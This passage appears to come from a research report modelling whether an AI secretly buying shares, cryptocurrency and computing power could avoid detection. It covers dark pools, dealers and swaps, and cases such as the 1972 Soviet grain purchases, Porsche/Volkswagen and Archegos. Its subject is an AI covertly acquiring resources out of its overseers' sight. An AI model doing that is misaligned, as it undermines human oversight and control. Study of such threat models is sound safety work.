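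Activists might instead have been following the insiders. Insiders must report their trades within two days, but Chabakauri and colleagues found no increase in activists' trading two days after an insider bought. They also considered leaks, since brokers sometimes tip off favoured clients and activists sometimes tell friendly investors, but neither has much reason to warn the target company's managers. The pattern also held in openly hostile campaigns, where a deliberate warning is least likely.

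The response is still small. Even when an activist was buying, insiders bought nothing on more than 98% of days. An outsider who saw an insider buy could nearly double the estimated odds that an activist was buying too, but those odds start very low. Insiders' purchases probably understate how often they knew, since many may have noticed the activist and done nothing, particularly as companies restrict when insiders can trade. But there is no evidence that most targets knew an activist was buying.

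If an AI bought a large stake for no reason the executives could see, they would probably conclude that the buyer was an activist.

### Fast traders who joined in

High-frequency traders use fast computers to trade many times a day and usually end the day holding little. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2016) uses the trading records of four large institutions that bought and sold Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013, along with trades by ten high-frequency firms that the exchange identified by name. The sample contains 5,910 metaorders, which are large orders split into smaller "child" orders. The average metaorder was worth $1.9 million, or 4% of a day's volume, and consisted of 135 child orders.

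In the first hour of a purchase, the fast traders mostly sold to the institution. If the purchase went on for several hours, they switched to buying, and by the end of a long purchase they had bought more than they had sold. Their early selling suggests that they did not recognise these purchases at the start.

The institutions' trading costs varied widely with the fast traders' behaviour. On average, the institutions paid 7.4 basis points (0.074%) more than the starting price. This cost was 46% lower when fast traders traded against the metaorder by one standard deviation more than usual, and 169% higher when they traded with it to the same degree. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the fast traders caused the difference, since both groups could have been reacting to the same news. To check, they looked at similar days when none of the four institutions was trading. Fast traders still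 traded against price movements on those days but did not switch sides, so the switch seems to be a response to the metaorders.

Before fast traders joined a metaorder, the institution behind it had usually traded more aggressively than normal, with larger child orders and a higher participation rate. This agrees with the theory that a hurried buyer is easier to detect. In the published version, van Kervel and Menkveld report that fast traders joined the most informed metaorders. An AI with no special information might therefore attract fewer fast traders, either because its orders look different or because they are less profitable to join.

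Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied a Canadian rule change that led high-frequency traders to send fewer orders. Bid–ask spreads widened, but large institutional trades moved prices less, especially when the institution was well informed. This is better causal evidence than the Swedish study provides, because the rule change did not depend on what any institution was buying.

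Fast traders can compete with a large buyer without having detected it. Korajczyk and Murphy estimate that about two thirds of fast traders' competition with institutions came from managing their own holdings, since a firm that has just sold shares to a large buyer often needs to buy some back. They attribute the remaining third to deliberate trading alongside metaorders the traders had inferred. The traders inferred these orders from past price movements, the imbalance of trades, and the imbalance of orders waiting in the book, all of which other well-equipped observers can also see.

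The Swedish study treats each day's trading by an institution as a separate metaorder, so it shows detection within hours but not whether anyone linked one day's purchases to the next over several months. Firms that aim to end each day with few holdings may have little reason to look for such links.

### Noticing a buyer without knowing who it is

Standard price measures did not detect buying by activists and many illegal insiders, while some people who watched order flow or settlement closely did. But even an observer who correctly guesses that someone is buying may not know how many buyers there are. van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) found that the 30,092 institutional metaorders they examined in Finnish shares in 2007 often overlapped. During an average metaorder, other institutions' metaorders in the same direction made up 8.2% of the market's volume. A single buyer with a fairly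 high participation rate would account for about the same share, so several ordinary funds could easily look like one large fund.

Fast traders can profit without knowing who is buying, because they need only predict that the buying will continue. Executives want to know who the buyer is, but they can infer only a likely type of investor from order flow. Brokers are better placed to identify the buyer, since they know their own clients. Menkveld (2017), in *Cat and Mouse Play between Investors and HFTs*, points out that trading alongside large investors may have been easier when human brokers handled every order and saw their clients' buying directly.

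An overseer also can't count on people who notice hidden buying to report it. The fast traders and company insiders who noticed it in these studies bought shares themselves, and they stood to earn less if everyone else found out. The public usually learned of the activist from the Schedule 13D, and by then the average filer owned 7.68% of the company.

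## Fragmented exchanges, dark pools and over-the-counter markets

The order-flow tests assume that an observer can see nearly every trade and tell whether the buyer or the seller started it. That assumption has weakened. In July 2026, 50.1% of the shares traded in the United States were traded off the exchanges, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a monthly briefing from the exchange company Cboe. Most of these trades become public within seconds, but outsiders don't see the order beforehand or learn the names afterwards. However, a broker, the venue's operator or a dealer on the other side of the trade nearly always knows who the customer is.

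### How each venue matches a trade

Each exchange runs its own order book, so a share now trades in many books at once. Eight national exchanges and Nasdaq traded US listed shares in 2005. Now 17 exchanges do, and regulators have approved three more, according to Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026). The law firm attributes much of this growth to an SEC rule that protects the best displayed prices, because the rule effectively requires brokers to connect to every exchange that displays them. In June 2026, the SEC proposed dropping the rule.

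Splitting a purchase across many exchanges hides little in the United States, because a common data feed publishes the trades from all of them. Britain has no such feed for shares yet. The British market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its final rules for one in July 2026, alongside its *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026).

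Even a lit venue, an exchange that displays its waiting orders, usually accepts some hidden orders. Exchanges also run auctions, in which they collect orders and then execute as many as possible at a single price. The biggest auction is usually at the close of trading. Periodic auctions, which are common in Europe, work the same way but take place throughout the day and may last a fraction of a second. Neither the buyer nor the seller initiates a trade in an auction, so an observer can't classify it as a purchase or a sale.

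A dark pool shows no orders before it matches them. Many pools match orders halfway between the best bid and the best offer on the exchanges. If the best bid is $99.98 and the best offer is $100.02, the pool matches buyers with sellers at $100.00, and each side saves two cents a share. But a buyer might wait all day without finding a seller.

Most trades in dark pools are now small, although newspapers tend to describe the pools as places for large trades, as City AM's *FCA to publish London share trading data to defend UK public markets* does. Blocks, usually defined in the United States as trades of at least 10,000 shares, made up only 3.32% of institutions' volume on these venues in the last quarter of 2025, a record low, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*. A large buyer in a dark pool therefore still has to split its metaorder into child orders.

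Dealers trade against their clients with their own money. A client asks for a price, and if it accepts the dealer's quote, the dealer sells it shares that the dealer already holds or has yet to buy. In Britain and the EU, a dealer that does this regularly is called a systematic internaliser. The dealer then usually wants to replace the shares it sold, so it buys more elsewhere. The client's demand still reaches the wider market, but later and under the dealer's name. In a dark pool, the buyer may instead meet an investor who wanted to sell anyway, and no further trade follows.

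In a negotiated block, a broker contacts investors who might take the other side and agrees on a price with them for the whole quantity. The average block trade in Europe was about €3.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to The TRADE's *Europe increasingly becoming a patchwork of auctions and off-exchange trading, finds report*. The $500 million purchase in the first section would take more than a hundred blocks of that size, unless the buyer found a shareholder selling a large stake.

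Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives let an investor gain or lose money on shares without owning them. In a total return swap, the dealer pays the client any rise in the share price plus the dividends, and the client pays the dealer any fall plus a financing fee. The dealer typically buys the shares to protect itself. The client puts down only part of the value as collateral, so $100 million might be enough for exposure to $500 million of shares. The investment firm Archegos built very large positions this way before it collapsed in 2021. But a swap is a poor substitute for shares if an AI wants influence over a company, because it gives the client no votes and the dealer's purchases push up the price much as the client's own would have.

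Dealing desks for cryptocurrencies work much like share dealers. The client asks for a quote on a large quantity, and the desk either sells from its own stock or buys the coins on several exchanges. The coins may then move on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the amount and the addresses. If the desk holds the coins for the client, there may be no transfer on the blockchain.

### What outsiders can see

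The venues differ most in what they reveal before a trade. Most share trades are published quickly afterwards, but trades in some other assets are published later or not at all.

| Venue | Visible before the trade | Visible after the trade | Who knows the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange order book | Displayed orders, without names | Price and size, almost at once | The buyer's broker |
| Dark pool | Nothing | Price and size, within ten seconds in the US; each pool's weekly volume, two to four weeks later | The buyer's broker, or the operator if the buyer deals with it directly |
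| Dealer | At most the dealer's own quote | Price and size; in Europe, sometimes not until the end of the day for large trades | The dealer |
| Negotiated block | Nothing, except to the investors contacted | As for dealers | The broker, and sometimes the seller |
| Equity swap | Nothing | In the US, an anonymous report of the swap; the dealer's share purchases look like any others | The dealer |
| Cryptocurrency desk | Nothing | Often no trade report; perhaps a transfer between unnamed accounts | The desk, if it checks its customers |

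American trade reports also leave out which side started the trade. Researchers usually infer this from the price, assuming that the buyer started a trade at the best offer and the seller started one at the best bid. This method doesn't work for trades at the midpoint between the two. In June 2026, 21.92% of off-exchange volume traded at the midpoint and 38.74% at the best quotes, according to Rosenblatt. Off-exchange trading was about 49% of total US volume that month, so off-exchange midpoint trades made up roughly 11% of the total.

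A slow buyer with a participation rate of 1% could make all its purchases there by taking part in about 9% of these trades. At a participation rate of 10%, it would have to take part in more than 90% of them, which is hardly possible.

### How much trading takes place off the displayed books

Off-exchange trading includes more than dark pools. Apollo's *More equity trading volume is now off-exchange* (2025) defines it as all trading executed outside an exchange, including negotiated trades and trades that firms fill internally. Off-exchange trading averaged 50.6% of US equity volume in 2025, up 3.61 percentage points from the year before, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). Virtu's *US Market Structure March 2026* (2026) reports that the share fell in March 2026 to its lowest since June 2024, and Virtu's *US Market Structure April 2026* (2026) reports that it recovered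 to 48.9% in April.

These figures count shares, so they give a lot of weight to low-priced stocks. The three largest exchange groups handled 45.1% of shares traded in February 2026 but 51.2% of the dollar value, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026). Off-exchange trading is therefore probably somewhat less than half of the total in dollars.

A large buyer can't reach all off-exchange trading either. Dark pools accounted for 17.74% of US volume in 2025, and Rosenblatt appears to include some dealers' own platforms in that figure. Much of the other off-exchange trading, which makes up a third of the market, consists of small investors' orders that brokers send to wholesalers, firms that fill the orders themselves. Large institutions can't normally trade with those orders directly. But the off-exchange figure leaves out hidden orders on the exchanges,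 which accounted for another 10.55% of US volume in January 2026, by Rosenblatt's count.

In Europe, displayed order books handle a smaller share. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and dealers, put it at 27% of "addressable" trading in the last quarter of 2025, according to The TRADE. Rosenblatt puts continuous trading on lit venues at 37.08% of the value traded in 2025, and at 32.08% in December, the lowest month. The two must be counting different sets of trades, because even the December figure is well above AFME's. Both put displayed books at less than half of trading.

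Many reported trades are technical, so the FCA separates out "addressable" trading. For example, a bank that moves shares between its own accounts may have to report a trade, even though no outside investor could have taken part in it. The FCA counts trading as addressable if market participants can interact with it and it contributes to setting prices, or is closely enough connected to trading that does. It excluded more than £835 billion of trades in 2025, about 24% of all reported trading in the 350 large and medium-sized British companies it studied. The term has no agreed legal definition, and some investors may have access to trading that others do not.

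For those companies, the share of trading on displayed order books fell from around 40% in 2019 to nearer 25% by April 2026. Systematic internalisers handled 20% in the first quarter of 2026. Bilateral trading, which also includes other trades agreed directly between two parties, made up almost 40%. Periodic auctions and systems where investors request quotes grew from 2% in 2018 to more than 6% in 2025.

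Anyone who looks only at the main London exchange misses most of the market. The FCA's *Market activity reporter for shares*, a public database, shows that addressable trading in British shares is consistently about three times what the primary exchange's data suggest. The other two thirds include trading through dealers, auctions and rival exchanges with displayed order books, so they aren't a measure of dark trading alone. The database gives the daily number, volume and value of trades in each share, so an observer can compare the size of a purchase with the whole market, but it doesn't include the direction of trades.

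Counting only the main exchange's volume overstates a buyer's participation rate. Suppose the main exchange reports £20 million of trading a day in a company's shares and the true total is £60 million. A buyer taking £2 million a day appears to have a participation rate of 10%, but the true rate is 3.3%. Under the square-root law, if volatility and the constant Y are the same, its price impact after any given number of days would be about 42% lower than the exchange's figures imply.

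### Whether dark trading weakens prices as signals

Haoxiang Zhu argued in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (2014) that dark pools can make prices on exchanges more accurate. They would make those prices less accurate if they kept informed trades off the exchanges, but informed traders have a reason to prefer an exchange. Suppose 60 buy orders and 40 sell orders of equal size reach a dark pool. Every seller finds a buyer, but only two thirds of the buyers find a seller. Informed traders tend to be on the crowded side because they are acting on the same news. Their orders are therefore less likely to be filled in the pool, whereas an exchange fills a market order immediately. Investors with no special information are spread more evenly between buying and selling, so the pool suits them better.

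Under certain conditions, adding a dark pool concentrates informed trading on the exchange and makes prices there more accurate. It also makes trading on the exchange more expensive, because market makers face a higher share of informed traders.

A large uninformed buyer fits neither group well. It has no news, but it always wants to buy, so it competes with the pool's other buyers for the same sellers. If the pool usually receives orders to buy 100,000 shares and sell 100,000, and the AI adds an order to buy 50,000, only two thirds of the shares sought can trade. The unfilled orders give the AI a reason to use exchanges and dealers as well, where it leaves more evidence.

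Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš (2015), in *Dark trading and price discovery*, measured how dark trading affected prices of Australian shares from 2008 to 2011. Dark trades carried less information than trades on the exchange. Low levels of dark trading were harmless or made prices more accurate, but prices became less accurate once dark trading exceeded about 10% of the value traded. They found this pattern only for smaller trades, and found no evidence that large blocks traded without prior display harmed price accuracy.

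US dark pools are well above the 10% threshold, but that threshold comes from one country with different venues, and later work found that the type of venue matters. Foley and Putniņš (2016), in *Should we be afraid of the dark?*, used new restrictions on dark trading in Canada and Australia as a natural experiment. Dark venues where traders could post hidden orders at a range of prices reduced trading costs and made prices more efficient. They found no consistent effect for venues that matched only at the midpoint. Menkveld, Yueshen and Zhu (2017), in *Shades of Darkness*, found that US trading shifts from midpoint pools toward the exchanges after company news or a jump in market volatility, when investors become less willing to wait. A patient buyer could stay in the pools then but would find fewer sellers there.

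Limits on dark pools don't necessarily bring orders back to the displayed books. In October 2025 the EU replaced its two caps on dark trading with a single one. Dark trading fell, and The TRADE reports that the displaced orders went mainly to periodic auctions, whose market share rose by 1.3%. AFME's *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* (2026) says it is too early to judge the long-term effect. It also found that the amount traded on lit venues has been broadly stable since 2017, so their falling share mostly reflects growth elsewhere.

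Oxera's *The functioning of equity trading markets in the UK* (2024) makes the strongest recent case for concern. A trader who leaves the exchange saves money but ignores what displayed orders contribute to everyone's prices. Other venues also have an incentive to draw uninformed investors away from the exchange, which leaves a riskier mix of traders there. Market makers then charge more, which drives away more uninformed investors, and the dark venues end up copying exchange prices of declining quality. The London Stock Exchange's owner commissioned the report and would gain from more trading on displayed books. Yet Oxera also found that investors' trading costs, excluding fees, had been stable for six years, which suggests that this spiral had not gone far.

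More recent British data suggest the same. Bid–ask spreads have widened, but so have those in other European markets, and the quantity displayed has grown. The FCA sees no need at present to push trading back to the exchanges.

Less accurate prices would hardly make a hidden buyer harder to detect, because the price test already failed against a buyer with a participation rate of 10%. Losing the direction of trades hinders detection more, because the order-flow test depends on it.

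### What leaks when investors discuss an order beforehand

Finding the other side of a large trade often means telling people about it. In a market sounding, before a deal is announced, a bank asks selected investors in confidence whether they would take part. The FCA's *Market soundings in UK equity capital markets* (2026) covers 63 British deals from January 2023 to June 2025, each worth more than £50 million, using details collected from five banks. The banks had sounded out investors for 90% of the deals.

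The FCA concentrated on 50 accelerated bookbuilds, in which a company or a large shareholder sells shares quickly to a group of investors. The banks contacted 33 investors on average, and 87 in one case. To look for leaks, the FCA compared trading during the sounding with trading in the previous 30 days. It used only companies in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250 share indices because their shares trade often enough for this comparison.

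Trading volume in the shares fell by 13% on average during the soundings, while volume in the wider market rose by 5%. Volume in the shares fell in 70% of the deals. This is most likely because investors who accept a sounding receive inside information and then restrict their own trading in the shares. Spreads moved by one basis point or less, the quantity on display fell by only 1% to 2%, and prices behaved much as they had before. Contacting more investors didn't lead to a larger fall in volume.

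A 13% drop is a weak signal for anyone watching a single company, because daily volume often varies by more than that for no obvious reason. The deals were large, from twice to nearly 300 times a day's average volume. The 5% stake in the first section, at ten days' volume, is well within this range. Dozens of investors can apparently know about a deal of that size for a day or more without it showing in the market.

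These were sales, however, and the sellers followed rules designed to prevent leaks. The banks first described a deal without naming the company, each investor had to agree to hear more, and the law barred those who agreed from exploiting what they heard. Most soundings for sales by existing shareholders ended within a day. If a buyer spent months asking shareholders whether they would sell, they would have far more time to talk, and any who realised how much the buyer wanted could hold out for a higher price.

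Older American evidence is less reassuring for traders trying to hide a large order. *The Upstairs Market for Large-Block Transactions* (Keim and Madhavan, 1996) examined 5,625 trades from 1985 to 1992 that brokers had negotiated away from the exchange floor. Prices moved in the direction of the trade before it took place, and they moved further before larger trades. Keim and Madhavan interpreted this as evidence that information leaked while brokers looked for counterparties. The same pattern could arise if investors placed large orders after prices had begun to move, so the study doesn't establish how much information leaked.

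Brokers can also pass on what they learn from executing an order. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio, Franzoni and Landier, 2019) examined funds that had to sell large portfolios quickly. Other clients of the same brokers were more likely to sell alongside these funds than to buy from them, which raised the funds' costs by about 40%. Dark pool operators have misused such knowledge too. In 2015 the brokerage ITG agreed to pay $20.3 million over SEC charges that it had run a secret trading desk using live information about its customers' orders.

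### How far these venues change a buyer's visibility

The earlier order-flow test detected a 10% buyer after about 27 days, when the buyer held 2.7% of the $50 billion company. That figure allowed for the persistence of other investors' orders. Suppose half of the buyer's purchases take place at off-exchange midpoints, where the observer can't tell who started the trade, and the noise in the remaining data stays the same. The test then takes more than 150 days, by which time the buyer holds over 15% of the company.

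To do this, the buyer would need to take part in nearly half of all off-exchange midpoint trades in the company's shares for seven months. Outsiders might not notice, but the pools' operators almost certainly would. At a participation rate of 1%, the buyer would need only about 5% of those trades, but the order-flow test already couldn't detect such a slow buyer. Dark pools therefore add the most concealment for a fast buyer, but their operators are also most likely to notice one.

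If a buyer acquires a 5% stake from one shareholder in a single block trade, there is no long run of purchases for a statistical test to detect. A public report shows one very large trade but names neither party. The seller knows it has sold the stake, and the broker knows who bought it.

These firms often have incomplete information. The operator of a dark pool may see only the broker that sent an order, while a dealer knows its own client but not what the client has bought from other dealers. But regulators can combine records from several venues. Even a firm that knows the client may not know that an AI is making the decisions. If an AI already manages a fund's portfolio, the account with the dealer is in the fund's name, and large purchases by established funds are routine.

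## Cases of very large hidden purchases

In the summer of 1972, the Soviet Union bought more than a quarter of that year's American wheat crop, and senior American officials said afterwards that they hadn't known how much it was buying until the purchases were over. In 2008, a single buyer built up a position equivalent to more than half of the available shares in Volkswagen, and in 2021 another did the same with the American media company ViacomCBS. All three positions were far larger than the 5% stake in the earlier calculations. The buyers dealt with a handful of exporters or banks rather than relying on a long run of small anonymous trades, and each exporter or bank knew only its own part of the total.

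### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

Drought had left much of the Soviet winter wheat without its usual snow cover, and a cold spell in January may have killed up to 30% of the crop, according to John Fialka, who investigated the purchases for the *Washington Star*. On 29 June, buyers from the Soviet grain trading agency, Exportkhleb, began telephoning American exporters from a Washington hotel. Another Soviet team was in the city to settle a credit agreement, which the two governments signed on 8 July. The agreement committed the Soviet Union to buying at least $200 million of American grain within a year. By mid-August, Exportkhleb had agreed to buy about $700 million of wheat alone.

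Six companies sold the Soviet Union 428 million bushels of wheat (11.7 million tonnes), according to *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Continental Grain sold nearly half, and no other company sold more than 83 million bushels. *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight* (Luttrell, 1973) gives a slightly higher total of 440 million bushels, which was 30% of average annual US production over the previous five years. World grain trade the year before was 106 million tons, according to *The 1972-73 Food Price Spiral* (Schnittker, 1973), so the purchase equalled about 11% of it.

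At first the price rose only a little. The GAO's daily figures show the main export wheat rising 7.4%, from $1.68 a bushel on 3 July, just before the sales started, to $1.81 on 2 August. Daily changes over that month had a standard deviation of about 1%, so random movement over the 21 trading days would typically be 4.8%. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore about 1.6, well below 3. By early August, Schnittker writes, reports put the sales at nearly 10 million tons, so Exportkhleb had already bought most of its wheat. The price then jumped 13% in three trading days. This was the sharpest rise, and it came at about the time the market learned of the purchases.

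The price was slow to react partly because the exporters had agreed to fixed prices for wheat that they didn't yet own. On 4 July, the five companies that showed the GAO their records had together sold 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought. They kept buying as prices rose, and didn't have enough wheat to cover all their sales until late September, when it cost $2.40 a bushel. Exportkhleb had paid them an average of $1.61. A government export subsidy made up much of the difference. The subsidy cost $316 million that fiscal year, although only $67 million had been budgeted, and about half of the money went to the Soviet sales.

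An AI that signed fixed-price contracts with suppliers would pass on its price impact in the same way. The market price would rise when the suppliers bought what they had promised, and the suppliers would pay the higher price instead of the AI.

Each exporter knew its own sales, but the GAO found no sign that any of them had known of the Soviet plans in advance, since none had built up unusual stocks. The US Department of Agriculture already had some of the information needed to add up the sales. Large grain traders reported their holdings and commitments every week to the Commodity Exchange Authority, a regulator inside the department, but the officials who ran the export subsidy didn't receive these reports. The GAO concluded that complete reports, properly compared, would have alerted the officials sooner. The officials replied that a weekly report could arrive too late and that the forms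 didn't separate exports from domestic business. Both objections are reasonable, but the buying lasted about six weeks, so even a late report could have revealed part of it.

The news broke in August, after a man who called himself John Smith and said he worked for British intelligence telephoned a trade publication several times. Fialka never identified the caller. Fialka also accused the Department of Agriculture of suppressing reports on the Soviet harvest. The CIA disputed part of this in a comment on the articles, noting that a July telegram from Moscow, which estimated the harvest at 10 million tons below that of 1971, went into an unclassified report nine days later. Public reports of Soviet crop trouble had been circulating since February, so traders had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to buy grain, but they didn't know how much.

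Even after the news, traders expected only a moderate rise. On 15 August, wheat for delivery the following May cost $1.85 a bushel in Chicago, but by May the price was $2.71. Luttrell attributes much of the later increase to events nobody could have foreseen that summer, including poor harvests in other countries and a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal, an animal feed. The Soviet purchases therefore can't explain all of the near-tripling in wheat prices by August 1973.

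The Soviet Union hid large grain purchases again a few years later. In 1975 it agreed to tell Washington if its yearly purchases rose above 8 million tons, but Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* reports that it later secretly signed contracts for 18 to 20 million tons.

### Porsche and Volkswagen

In July 2005, a committee of the families that controlled Porsche secretly resolved to acquire 80% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, which carry votes. The state of Lower Saxony owned nearly all of the other 20%. *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of a criminal trial to reconstruct what followed. Porsche bought some of the shares itself and, for others, used cash-settled options, which pay out when the share price rises but deliver no shares.

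The public knew that Porsche was buying Volkswagen shares, but not how many. Porsche announced targets of about 20% in September 2005, up to 31% in March 2007 and over 50% in March 2008. By the day after the last announcement, its shares and options already totalled more than 61%. A week later it denied press reports that it was aiming for 75%, and by the end of July it had passed 72%. Its official disclosure on 16 September 2008 showed a holding of 35.14%, according to *Porsche makes €6.83bn on VW options*.

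Volkswagen's shares cost less than €100 when Porsche started buying options in 2005 and €211 on Friday 24 October 2008. Investors could easily attribute this rise to the stake that Porsche had announced, so it revealed little about the purchases Porsche had not announced.

Short sellers' behaviour is better evidence of how little the market knew. On that Friday, many still owed Volkswagen shares that they had borrowed and sold, which they would not have chosen to do had they worked out Porsche's true position. On Sunday, Porsche announced that it held 42.6% of the ordinary shares and options on another 31.5%, or 74.1% in all. With Lower Saxony's 20.1%, that left only 5.8% to trade, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. Short sellers rushed to buy back shares that were hardly available. The price passed €1,005 on Tuesday and closed at €512 on Wednesday.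 Allen and colleagues put the short sellers' losses at more than €20 billion.

Maple Bank, the German arm of a Canadian financial group, had sold Porsche the options. Other banks held Volkswagen shares to hedge related contracts, but none reported a holding above 5%, so an outsider who read every filing would have missed most of the position.

Porsche said it made the announcement because it had discovered far more short positions than it expected and wanted to let short sellers close them "without rush". Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche meant to force the price up to save itself from insolvency, and they estimate that it gained at least €6 billion. Volkswagen's shares had been falling since mid-October, and Porsche faced demands for more collateral almost every day. Prosecutors never obtained a conviction for market manipulation, so the motive remains disputed. Porsche had planned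 to reach 75% in 2009, and in calmer markets it might have hidden its full position for several more months.

The same year, the German company Schaeffler revealed that it had built up a stake of almost 36% in the tyre maker Continental, mostly through similar contracts. It had made no regulatory disclosure, and the German regulator concluded that the law hadn't required any.

### Archegos and ViacomCBS

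Archegos was a New York firm that invested the personal fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. Most of its positions were total return swaps, and the banks that sold the swaps typically held the shares. The figures here come from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) and were allegations when the SEC filed it. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

Archegos had positions worth $10.2 billion in March 2020 and more than $160 billion a year later. The largest was in ViacomCBS:

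| Date | Shares held directly or through swaps | Value | Implied share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2020 | 49 million | $1.2 billion | $24 |
| 1 October 2020 | 123 million | $3.4 billion | $28 |
| 1 January 2021 | 185 million | $6.7 billion | $36 |
| 22 March 2021 | 286 million | $28.6 billion | $100 |

In the first of these three periods, Archegos added 74 million shares and the price rose by about 14%. If the shares had a daily volatility of 3%, random movement over those three months would have a standard deviation of about 24%, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.6. In the next period, Archegos added 62 million shares and the ratio was 1.3. By New Year, it had a very large position in ViacomCBS that was not clearly detectable from the price.

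In the last period, by contrast, Archegos added 101 million shares in under three months, the price rose by 176%, and the ratio was about 8. For a buyer with a participation rate of 30% over those 54 trading days, the square-root law would have predicted a rise of only about 10%, and assuming permanent, proportional impact would have given about 41%. One likely reason for the much larger rise is that Archegos was no longer trying to be discreet. Hwang had once told his traders to avoid moving the market, but the SEC alleges that he now wanted prices to rise, and that the firm's trading in its largest holdings often reached 30% of daily volume. Other investors probably also bought because the price was going up. The episode is therefore a poor guide to the price impact of a buyer who wants to stay hidden.

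The Archegos case shows how people can misread a price rise far too large to be chance. The SEC found no public news to explain the increase, and the shares moved differently from other technology stocks. Yet investors and the company's own executives took the rise for ordinary supply and demand, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Charged in Connection with Multibillion-Dollar Collapse of Archegos Capital Management*. Even inside Archegos, the cause wasn't obvious. In June 2020, one of the firm's analysts asked Hwang whether that day's rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength. Hwang replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying."

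By late March 2021, Archegos controlled more than half of the freely traded shares of ViacomCBS, and prosecutors say that no one outside the firm knew. About a dozen banks each knew their own contracts with it. In February, an employee at one bank noticed that the largest disclosed shareholders of GSX, a Chinese education company that Archegos had also bought into, were mostly banks, which suggested that they were holding shares on behalf of swap clients. He worried that Archegos might have almost 20% of the company, when it had about 59%. When he asked, Archegos's head trader misled him into thinking that the other banks were holding the shares for other clients, and his bank let Archegos buy more.

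Archegos collapsed in the last week of March, when some of its holdings fell in value and it couldn't meet the banks' demands for collateral. The companies it had invested in lost more than $100 billion of market value within days. A month later, ViacomCBS's share price was back at about $42.

Both Archegos and Porsche ran into trouble because their contracts required them to put up cash when prices fell. An AI that paid for its assets in full would avoid this risk, but it would need far more money up front. It would also have to disclose its stake if it bought more than 5% of an American company's shares outright.

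### A bitcoin sale through a dealer

A large client sale tests whether a dealing desk can absorb an order without moving the price much. On 25 July 2025, the digital-asset firm Galaxy announced that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for an investor who had held them since the currency's early years. That was about 0.4% of all bitcoin in existence. Galaxy said the sale was part of the client's estate planning, so the client probably had no special view about where the price was heading.

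The price fell by roughly 3% around the time of the announcement and recovered most of the loss within a day or two. Bitcoin's daily volatility is 2%, so its price often moves 3% in two days by chance. This fits the idea that a dealer can find buyers for a very large order without moving the price much. But bitcoin was near a record high that month and demand was unusually strong, so a seller in a weak market might have done worse.

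However, the sale was partly visible. People who monitor the blockchain noticed in early July when the coins moved for the first time in 14 years, and later that month they saw large transfers to Galaxy. They could see the quantity and guess that a sale was coming, but they couldn't identify the owner, whom Galaxy knew from the start. A buyer would leave less of a trail at first than this seller did, because new purchases don't begin with a famous dormant account.

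### OpenAI's memory agreements

Shares and bitcoin would be useful to an AI mainly because it could exchange them for other things. But it would need computing power directly, to run more copies of itself or train a successor. Computing power depends on chips that only a few companies make.

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix for DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers. The target for future supply was 900,000 wafers (silicon discs that are each cut into many chips) a month, or around 40% of world DRAM production by industry estimates. The announcement gave no prices or binding schedule.

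Each manufacturer knew about its own negotiations, but it isn't clear from the announcement how much either knew about the other's. The scale seems to have surprised the rest of the market, since SK Hynix's shares rose about 10% the next day. If the manufacturers' own shareholders hadn't anticipated the agreements, other memory customers probably hadn't either.

Memory prices were rising before the announcement, because demand from AI data centres was growing and manufacturers had moved production towards the kinds of memory that AI chips use. Afterwards they rose much faster. Reuters reported that Samsung's price for a common 32-gigabyte server module rose 60%, from $149 in September to $239 in November. OpenAI's agreements can't explain all of this, because other technology companies were also trying to secure supplies. But a customer who learns that one buyer may take 40% of future output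 has a good reason to order early, and early orders push prices up further.

As with the Soviet wheat, a few suppliers promised a very large quantity, and most of the price rise came after the deals became public. But OpenAI announced its agreements long before it could receive most of the memory. A buyer who wanted secrecy would have had to keep two large listed companies quiet for years while they built the factories.

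### Chips, data centres and power

An anonymous buyer of shares can trade with thousands of sellers, none of whom cares who is buying. Advanced chips come from a few companies that do care who their customers are. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. When chips are scarce, manufacturers decide which customers to supply, so a large new buyer has to persuade them that it is worth serving.

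Chip and electricity supply contracts also run for months or years, and a customer has to state in advance how much it will want. A chip manufacturer therefore learns the full amount from the buyer's order, whereas a share buyer can split its purchase into small orders that don't directly show how much more it will buy.

The buyer then has to put the chips in a data centre, which needs land, building permits and an agreement with the local power company. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts consumes as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites partly from satellite images and permits. It estimates that the largest one operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. No one could hide a building like that, though its owner might hide what its computers were doing.

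Renting avoids the building work. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor introduced in 2022. The table compares rentals of several sizes with that total, using an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server. Actual rents vary a good deal with contract length and market conditions.

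| H100s rented | Share of the world total at the end of 2025 | Power | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 1.3 megawatts | $26 million |
| 19,000 | 0.13% | 25 megawatts | $500 million |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 130 megawatts | $2.6 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7% | 1,300 megawatts | $26 billion |

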